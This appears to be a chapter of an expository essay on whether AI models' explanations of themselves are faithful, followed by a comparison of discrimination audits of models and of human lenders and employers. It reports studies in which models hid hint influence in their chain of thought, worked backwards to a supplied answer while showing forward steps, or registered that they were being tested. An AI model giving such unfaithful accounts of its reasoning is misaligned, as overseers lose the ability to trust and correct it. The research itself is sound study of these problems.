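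Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, but their explanations never mentioned this cue. When the cue favoured a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

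In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers put an answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the supplied answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which a reasoning model used a hint in the question while writing that it saw none.

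In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers examined a model's activations as it responded to a hint. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a note that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A reader who saw only the written steps would have thought the calculation had produced the answer.

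More recent models mention hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). These rates depend on how acknowledgements are identified. The main results used a version of Claude Sonnet to judge them. A separate two-stage procedure gave a lower rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (71.9% instead of 81.0%) but higher rates for GPT-OSS-120B (94.7% instead of 84.9%) and the DeepSeek model (97.6% instead of 89.9%).

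The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 39% in Anthropic's 2025 test and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, so much of the apparent improvement may come from different hints or more lenient grading.

How much a reader learns about a model's decision also depends on which text they read. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the answer often includes a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. Only the answer acknowledged it in 0.5%, neither did in 11.8%, and both did in the remaining 32% or so. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases, compared with nearly nine in ten for someone who also read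 the chain of thought.

### What a missing hint shows

Researchers disagree about how much an unmentioned hint counts against the faithfulness of a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C first and find a sound argument for it. That argument would be part of how the model reached C, even if the chain of thought, like the shoppers' accounts of the stockings, left out an influence.

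Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can make models look less faithful than they are, and that a chain of thought need not describe every internal calculation. But they require it to include all the critical causes of the answer, and a hint that changes the answer is clearly one. This requirement seems right for anyone who wants to predict what the model will do next. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will wrongly expect the same answer when it is removed.

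The disagreement matters in practice because many researchers treat the chain of thought as a record of how a model decides. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the case for safety depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

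A language model's own words become part of the text it works from, so it can use a chain of thought as a person uses scratch paper. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. If it first writes that the third side is 13 cm, it can use that number when it adds up the sides. The text is then part of the process that produces the answer. But a model may also be able to get the answer without the text, and write the steps anyway.

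In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They removed parts of this reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the reasoning was post hoc. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes their results on eight multiple-choice tests. Answers depended more on the written reasoning as models grew to 13 billion weights, then less as they grew further.

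Larger models may have been able to answer without writing anything down, as the paper's title suggests. An adult who counts out 8 and 5 on request would still answer 13 if someone interrupted the counting. This shows that they already knew the sum, not that they are hiding how they got it. A capable model's written steps might even match steps it carries out internally, although it would give the same answer without writing them down.

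An answer can also depend on a chain of thought that leaves out something important. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the triangle problem that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model might copy this sum into its last step and answer 32. Changing that step would change the answer, so the answer depends on it, but a reader would not know that the mistake came from the prompt. This chain of thought would pass Lanham's test but fail a hint test.

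Some of the steps a model writes out have no effect on its answer. Barez and colleagues describe models that wrote that the third side of a triangle was 16 cm and then, without correcting the error, used 13 cm to calculate the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm instead of 30 cm. The models must have found the right length in some other way, perhaps from memory.

Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and giving reasons also applies to language models. A chain of thought is probably most informative on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, and least informative about quick judgements, which are also the ones human experts find hardest to explain.

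### How a model added 36 and 59

Language models can do even simple arithmetic differently from how they describe doing it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report that the model used two kinds of process at once. One worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Such an entry gives the approximate sum but not its last digit. The other process calculated more exactly.

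When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. It didn't mention the lookup table. The school method does give the right answer, and it must have appeared many times in the model's training text, which is unlikely to contain any description of the model's own method. Nisbett and Wilson's participants made the same kind of mistake when they explained their choices with commonly held theories.

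Training adjusted the model's weights until its sums were right, and the model never learned its actual method as a set of instructions. In this respect, it is more like the typists who could not say where the keys were than like Anderson's geometry student, who began with a rule he could state.

### Predicting one's own answers

A language model can sometimes infer facts about itself from text it has written. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini's temperature low and asked whether it was high or low. Gemini correctly answered that it was low, citing its consistent and unsurprising responses. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report. But anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text, so the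 report does not show privileged access to the setting.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. This parallels the comparison of people who chose homes with observers who had seen all their choices. A typical question described a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked what the second letter of the model's response would be. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of correct answers to such questions about itself, trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, and then tested both on new kinds of prompt. They also repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

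| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training examples did not close the gap. When the researchers trained GPT-4o further to change its responses, its predictions matched its new responses (35.4%) more often than its old ones (21.7%), although it had been given no new facts about itself.

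Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model could work out how it would complete the sentence, and then report the second letter. Similarly, a person can correctly predict what they would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu, without knowing why they like the dish. Self-simulation would also explain why the models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write. A model would have too much to work out before writing the first word.

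The models had no such advantage on a question much closer to the hint test. Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would switch its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it for Llama 76.5% of the time. So the evidence for privileged access covers a model's predictions of what it would write, but not of what would influence it.

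Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the further possibility that a model's advantage over an observer comes only from its similarity to itself. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. A fairer test would use a very similar model as the observer, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

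Song and colleagues tested 21 models on grammar without any extra training. They used pairs of sentences that were almost identical, only one of which was grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly, as

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model gives to writing that sentence. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's.

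The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Most models did well on both measures, but their answers and probabilities often disagreed about particular sentences. Evidently, the knowledge of grammar that models use to answer questions only partly overlaps with the knowledge they use to write. People can also write grammatical sentences while misstating the rules, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride a bicycle with a false idea of how he does it.

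The two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and before this training the models did about as badly as someone who always guessed the most common response. Perhaps models can acquire privileged access but rarely use it unprompted.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can change a model's internal state in a known way and ask whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a concept such as bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get the direction for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that someone might plant a thought in it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected a planted thought.

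To answer correctly, the model had to name the planted concept and report detecting something before it wrote the word. Otherwise it might only have noticed that it kept writing about, say, bread, as typists can find a key by watching their fingers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey planted the concept at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no planted concept, it never reported detecting one. Planting a concept did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so it was not simply becoming more agreeable.

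The model failed more often than it succeeded. In one case, after Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its wording, but the model didn't report noticing it. Even when the model reported a concept correctly, it may have made up some of the details. It often described how the thought felt, for instance as something arriving from outside, and Lindsey had no way to check these descriptions.

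Lindsey also ran an experiment much like the choice blindness studies, inserting an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asking whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to say it had meant to write it. Since the text was the same in both cases, the model's judgement depended partly on its earlier internal state, whereas people who defended a photograph they had rejected may have relied on the card in their hand.

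Later studies examined why models miss so many planted concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found some much easier to detect than others. A concept's direction alone accounted for 44.4% of the variation in how often the model detected it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally reported no planted concept, although its middle layers contained a clear signal that one was present. The signal faded in the last layers, just before the output.

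Pearson-Vogel and colleagues partly restored the signal by giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the model was not simply saying yes more often. Similarly, neonatal nurses described signs of infection only after interviewers found the right way to ask.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reached a more negative conclusion from over 78,000 measurements on eight models. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal calculation, or only pretended to, and asked the model whether anything had changed. A model with some insight should give a stronger "yes" to a randomly chosen real alteration than to a randomly chosen sham one more than half the time. The models did so 50.07% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

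Yet a simple probe could tell from the activations whether an alteration had taken place, with 95.8% accuracy in one of the two models that Ferrara examined most closely and 75.0% in the other. A model trained specifically to report alterations identified all 100 real ones and all 100 shams. One model without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer but expressed less confidence in it after a real alteration. Lindsey's results suggest that larger models may do better than Ferrara's, which had at most 15 billion weights.

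A model's self-report can also change with the wording of a prompt when nothing relevant has changed. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. They could use a tool that was described as clearing "internal buffers" but did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Szeider notes that the description may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Either way, the ratings did not reflect progress on the task.

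### Asking a model for its weights

The closest match to the human research on self-insight is *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Adam Morris, who led the rental studies. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height. The character scored each option by a weighted sum of its features, as in the standard model of the renters' choices, and picked the one with the higher score. The models saw 50 choices by each character but not the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess his preferences from common sense.

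The researchers then worked out each model's weights from its new choices, as psychologists do with doctors, and asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each feature. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without the training. People in the comparable studies averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films.

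The human and machine figures measure slightly different things. People in the rental studies had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, but the models could not look back at theirs. People also had their own preferences, which they may have known about for years, whereas the models had acquired theirs from a few thousand examples.

A suitable observer is also harder to find for a model than for a person. The people who guessed a renter's weights had seen all the renter's choices. A second model trained on Macbeth's choices would learn to choose like Macbeth, so it would no longer be an outsider. The results from the untrained models show that guessing from general knowledge is not enough, but those models had not seen the choices. The study therefore shows that models can report preferences that nobody has described to them, but not that they do so better than a well-informed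 observer could.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tracked how this ability developed in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained the model on similar choices and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They did not train it to report its weights.

| Checkpoint | Correlation between intended weights and weights revealed by choices | Correlation between revealed and reported weights |
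|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By checkpoint 1,000, the model already chose well but could barely describe how. It learned to describe its choices much later, when it had little left to learn about choosing. In Anderson's account, people learn in the opposite order, starting with a rule they can state and ending with a skill they may not be able to explain.

Atkinson and colleagues think the change depended on where the model stored its preferences. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce words could perhaps use them. To test this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly, changing only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This forced the model to store its preferences early, and its reports became markedly more faithful.

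They also checked whether choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. For 32 pairs of models, they scored how much each part mattered for each task and compared the scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 in models with faithful reports and 0.08 in models with unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two groups overlapped, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are false. The model might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, whose reports are accurate but do not come from the process they describe.

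Researchers can check whether a model's report and its decision have a common source, which goes further than the research on people. Morris and colleagues could only infer from the renters' accuracy that the renters probably had some direct awareness of how they chose. So far, though, researchers have checked this in models only for invented characters who follow a simple weighted sum, and many people do not choose that way.

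### Training models to explain themselves

If models can learn to report their weights by accident, training them to do it might work better. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.75 in the other. The training also improved the models' reports about choices they had not learned from the characters.

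A model trained to explain its decisions might only learn to repeat the explanations in its training data. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Introspective Coupling*. They asked a model how its answer would change if a hint were removed, and trained it on correct replies. This training slightly changed how the model responded to hints, which made some of those replies out of date. A model that merely repeated them would have described its old behaviour. But when the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

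This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to what it had been. Otherwise, the explanations matched the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 in the successful model and 0.53 in the unsuccessful one.

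Whether a word influences a model's answer is a separate question from whether the model's explanation mentions it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding "secretly" may change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changed the answer, and leave it out if it didn't.

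Models trained on labelled examples became good at saying whether an inserted word had changed their answer, but their explanations still rarely mentioned the words that had. So Cheah and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own explanations and received a reward whenever it mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer or left out one that had not.

The measure of success was the correlation between whether an inserted word mattered and whether the model mentioned it. This rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of the inserted words mattered, a model that mentioned 83% of those and 17% of the others would score 0.66, while one that mentioned every word would score zero. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to a different kind of influence, such as a user's stated opinion. A model trained this way may therefore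 still leave out influences that its developers did not think to include in the training.

### Turning internal states into text

A model's explanation of itself has to pass through whatever process produces its answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, instead translate its activations into English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how they work. One copy of the model receives a set of activations and writes a few short phrases about them. Another copy, which has only the earlier layers, reads the phrases and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces

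‖h − ĥ‖²

where h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstruction. The formula adds up the squared differences between them. If the phrases leave out something important, the second copy will not be able to reconstruct it.

For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The translations also helped developers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English speakers in another language, and the translations suggested that it was treating them as Russian. The developers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

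Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the phrases identify the activations, not that they describe them correctly. A postcode is enough to find a house but doesn't describe it. The two copies could also, in principle, develop a code that no human could read. To prevent this, the developers first train them on ordinary summaries of text and then penalise phrases that stray too far from that style. This keeps the phrases in readable English, but they can still be false.

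An experiment on rhyming provides better evidence. Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the translation of its activations indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the word in the translation corresponded to something that affected what the model wrote.

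Claims about what a model believes are harder to test. Some translations indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, and they changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would also happen if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial. Both descriptions would fit the same activations, but they would lead to different predictions when a real user's request happened to look like a test.

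## Testing a machine's decisions and testing a person's

An investigator can test a decision without relying on anyone's explanation of it. If a woman suspects that a bank refused her a loan because of her sex, the direct test is to submit the same application from a man. This is easy with a model but very hard with one loan officer.

An investigator with access to a model can copy it, so every test starts from the same state, unaffected by earlier tests. They can run it on a file, change one fact and run it again, as researchers do in a hint test, and repeat this thousands of times. They can also alter the model, for instance by removing the direction in its activations that seems to represent sex, and see which decisions change.

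A loan officer who receives the same file twice will probably remember it and may guess the purpose of the test. If the investigator waits until the officer has forgotten the file, the officer may decide differently for an unrelated reason, such as a recent run of bad loans. The officer's brain is also much harder to examine than the inside of a machine. A brain scanner averages over many thousands of nerve cells at each point, and nobody can temporarily remove an officer's awareness of an applicant's sex.

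Tracking a person's eyes reveals only where the person looks. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which people screening job applications spent an average of six seconds on each CV, and 80% of that time on six items, including the applicant's name. A name usually reveals the applicant's sex, but a screener can read it without being influenced by it.

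### Changing one field in 1,000 files

Suppose a bank gives an investigator its lending model and 1,000 applications. The investigator runs each file twice, once with the applicant marked as male and once as female, and changes nothing else. The results (invented here) might look like this:

| | Approved as female | Refused as female |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as male | 580 | 46 |
| Refused as male | 6 | 368 |

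Changing the field reversed the decision in 52 files, and in 46 of them the model approved the version marked "male" and refused the one marked "female". The investigator can identify those 46 files and tell each woman who submitted one that the bank's model would have approved her if the form had said "male".

If the bank uses a language model, the model's answers may vary by chance, so the investigator should also rerun the files unchanged. If ten decisions still reverse, some of the 52 reversals are probably due to chance.

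### When other fields carry the same information

A model can put women at a disadvantage even if changing the sex field reverses none of its decisions. Suppose the bank deletes that field, and the model takes 30 points off the score of anyone who has had a career break. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men have had one, women lose an average of 12 points and men lose 3. Changing an applicant's recorded sex would not affect the score, because the model does not receive it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm that is not given a person's sex may still use a proxy, which is other information correlated with sex.

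The investigator could change the career break as well, but then it is unclear which other details to change. A woman's job, working hours and first name may all be related to her sex, and changing all of them would produce a file about a different person. Changing only some of them may produce a file unlike any real one, such as that of a man who has taken maternity leave. The model may have learned from few such cases, so its answer could be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary applicants.

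Whether penalising career breaks is illegal depends on the jurisdiction. American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as sex) from disparate impact (using a rule that burdens one group more than another). A company may be able to defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing a good business reason for it.

A model can also produce many reversals because it is correcting for someone else's bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company whose managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model that isn't given each person's sex has to treat all the ratings alike, so it underestimates the women's future sales. If sex is included in the data, the model can learn that the ratings are useful only for men and ignore them for women. Changing the sex field would then change many of its predictions, even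 though it treats women better than the model without that field. The number of reversals measures how often sex affected the predictions, but someone still has to judge whether the effect was unfair.

### Sending matched applications to lenders

Researchers usually test human lenders by sending similar applications from men and women to many of them. Banks check identities, so Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) used real borrowers in Chile for *Bad Taste*. According to a 2020 draft by Montoya and colleagues, they recruited 404 men and women aged 25 to 35, with similar incomes, education and credit histories on average. They randomly assigned each person a loan amount and repayment period. Each person then emailed one request to each of four loan officers, making 1,616 requests in all.

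Women's approval rate was 18% lower than men's. If officers had approved 40% of the men's requests, for example, they would have approved about 33% of the women's. The researchers had also measured the officers' attitudes beforehand. In the draft, officers whose attitudes favoured men approved women's requests at a rate 54% lower than men's, and the other officers did not discriminate.

Montoya and colleagues also told some officers that Chilean women repay their loans more reliably than men. The biased officers changed their beliefs about repayment but discriminated just as much as before. Before seeing the statistics, such an officer might have sincerely explained a refusal by saying that women are a greater risk, but that belief was probably not the main cause of the decision.

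An experiment at a Turkish bank came closer to the test on the model. Researchers took the bank's past loan applications, randomly changed the applicant's sex on some of them, and asked loan officers to judge them. The Economic Research Forum (2019) reports that officers approved men and women equally often, but were 30% more likely to demand a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not) when the applicant appeared to be a woman. An investigator who counted only approvals would have missed this difference, and could make the same mistake when testing a model. Montoya and colleagues point out that the officers were making abstract decisions and never dealt with the applicants, so they might behave differently at work.

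Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not explain a particular refusal. Suppose human officers would decide the 1,000 invented files exactly as the model did. An officer who saw the same file twice would remember it, so the investigator sends some files as men's and others as women's. With enough files, the investigator would find that officers approve 62.6% of applications from men and 58.6% from women. If all 1,000 files came from women, the officers would refuse 414 of them. Sex could have decided as few as 40 of those refusals or all 414, because the officers might also refuse many files as men's that they would approve as women's. The investigator would know that the officers as a group favoured men, but could not tell any of the 414 women whether she was refused because of her sex.

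### Narrowing the search to one employer

Researchers have used the same method much more widely with job applications, because employers do not usually check an applicant's identity before replying. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. For each job, they sent four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other.

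Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce only about one false positive in a list that long.

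On average, men and women were about equally likely to hear back, but companies differed widely. Some favoured men and others favoured women, and the gaps roughly cancelled out. Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women.

Repeated testing can therefore show that a company discriminates, but it seldom shows that a particular manager does. The researchers could establish only that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies. For any given job, the person reading the applications may have treated everyone alike.

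Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, calculated how many applications it would take to catch discrimination at a single job. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that about 17% of jobs discriminated by race. Two applications from each racial group are too few to identify most of these jobs reliably. With ten applications per job, a regulator could detect 7% to 10% of the jobs that discriminate, while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 jobs, the regulator would catch about 12 to 17 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly accuse one or two others.

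More applications would help, but an employer who received hundreds for one job would be overwhelmed and might stop responding normally. A model can process any number of test files without this problem.

### The records an investigator needs

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. A court that suspects an employer of discrimination needs to know what rule the employer used and why. A manager may lie about this or may not know, and they cite Nisbett and Wilson on this point. An investigator cannot tell what an algorithm will decide by reading its code, but can run it and find out.

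They distinguish the program that judges applicants from the training procedure that produced it. People make the important choices before training, and an investigator can examine those choices if the company keeps records of:

- the outcome it chose to predict, such as whether a borrower repays
- the information about applicants that it allowed the model to use
- the training data and training procedure
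- the finished model, in a form that others can run

The outcome a model is trained to predict can matter a great deal. A bank that trained a model to imitate the Chilean loan officers would reproduce their bias against women. Training it to predict repayment would avoid this problem but leave another, because the bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them.

The records also make it harder to hide a bad motive. If a company claims that it ranked applicants by expected attendance because it values attendance most, its own performance reviews may show that it values other things more. An outsider could also train a new model on the same data. If the new model predicted the outcome much better, the company might have deliberately built a poor model that harmed one group. The outsider could then run the company's training procedure on invented data in which Black workers are more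 productive. If the resulting model still strongly favoured white applicants, the training procedure would need explaining.

Matched applications are experiments on people, although they are much less precise than experiments on algorithms, so Kleinberg and colleagues go somewhat too far when they say that only algorithms can be the subject of experiments. Their argument also fits a model with a fixed list of inputs better than a language model that reads a whole letter. The letter may have no field for sex, so an investigator would have to find every name, pronoun and hobby that hints at it. To reproduce a neural network exactly, an outsider would also need a record of the order of its training examples.

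The argument depends on access to the algorithm and its data. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules on keeping and disclosing records, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Firms that sell algorithms to government agencies often want to keep the details secret to protect their product. Other companies may not store the necessary data, especially for web searches and online advertising, where huge amounts of new data arrive constantly.

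If a company withholds its records, an investigator has to test its model much as they would test human lenders, by sending matched applications and comparing the results. They could not retrain the model or find out which proxies were available to it. If the company has since updated the model, the version that refused a particular customer may no longer exist. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to keep these records. They accept that this could be expensive, but note that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

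### What colleagues can ask

People are hard to test, but their colleagues can partly make up for this by using shared experience to anticipate their errors. A loan officer's colleagues have usually had similar training, dealt with similar customers and made similar mistakes. They can guess that an officer who has just approved several bad loans will be too cautious with the next customer, or that a new officer will be too impressed by a high salary. Nobody has a background similar enough to a model's to anticipate its errors in this way.

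Colleagues also know how to question a loan officer's decision. One might point out that the applicant's income is seasonal, or ask whether the officer would have approved the loan if the debts had been smaller. The officer's answers may not accurately describe how the decision was made, but they often contain claims that a colleague can check, such as that the debts are larger than the income can support. Skilled questioning can also bring out knowledge that the expert had not mentioned, as it did with surgeons and neonatal nurses. A language model can answer the same questions, but to find out what would have happened with smaller debts, it is better to change the figure and run the model again.

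A loan officer is also answerable for a decision. They may have to explain it to a manager or a court, and could lose their job if the explanation is unsatisfactory. This gives them a reason to check the file before deciding and to correct mistakes afterwards, although it does not give them any better access to the cause of the decision. A model has no job to lose, so the people who built it or chose to use it have to answer for what it does.

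### Are people's mistakes easier to predict?

Some human mistakes are easy to predict, such as answering 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle. If people can generally predict each other better than they can predict models, that would be an advantage of relying on people.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make a series of economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Another 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other people would choose. Those predicting GPT-4o's choices could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows the averages for three of the problems.

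| Choice | People's actual choice | Prediction for people | GPT-4o's actual choice | Prediction for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens risked on a gamble, out of 100 | 31 | 33 | 12 | 36 |
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 20 | 24 | 49 | 32 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 55% | 56% | 10% | 51% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. People expected GPT-4o to cooperate about half the time, roughly as often as people do, but it cooperated only a tenth of the time. In every problem, the average prediction for GPT-4o was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People with more experience of models like GPT-4o did not predict its choices better.

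People seem to have started from their own choices when predicting both GPT-4o and other people. Those who gave away more tokens expected both to give away more. This method works fairly well for predicting people, because people are alike, but fails for a model that chooses differently. The problems had no right answers, so the experiment did not measure how well people predict mistakes. The two groups also took part at different times and differed somewhat in background, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

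Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely the model was to get another right. They collected 18,972 such judgements, trained a program to predict them, and compared the predicted judgements with the answers of eight models. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a simple sum wrong. It also kept track of the players in a story about a football match but failed on an almost identical story.

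The researchers scored each model by how well its performance matched people's expectations:

- confidence, if the model's answer was right
- α × (1 − confidence), if it was wrong

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how much mistakes matter. Vafa and colleagues then scaled the average to the same range. When α was 1, which suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When α was 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

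That last difference is too small to support a strong claim that better models are less predictable. The scores themselves are more worrying, because when α is 99 the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model when it is wrong, and a score near 0.38 means they would have been a little over 60% confident in its wrong answers. All eight models are long out of date, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. He and colleagues cite this work as also showing that people make such predictions well about other people, but its main results concern only language models.

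People misplace their confidence in AI models partly because they judge them by what humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people take an AI system's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it is generally bad, and its success on a difficult task as strong evidence that it is generally good. This inference is sensible for a colleague, since a loan officer who cannot add is probably unfit to assess mortgages, but an AI system can fail at something easy and still be very good at something hard. Asking the model where it will fail may not help. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes research in which GPT-5 predicted its own failures barely better than chance.

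The evidence therefore suggests that people are easier to predict than machines from a few examples and general experience. It is less clear that this holds after extensive testing. A bank can run a model on 10,000 past loans and measure how often it makes mistakes with, say, self-employed applicants. It could not get a loan officer to judge that many files under the same conditions, and the officer might judge some of them differently the following week.

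## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

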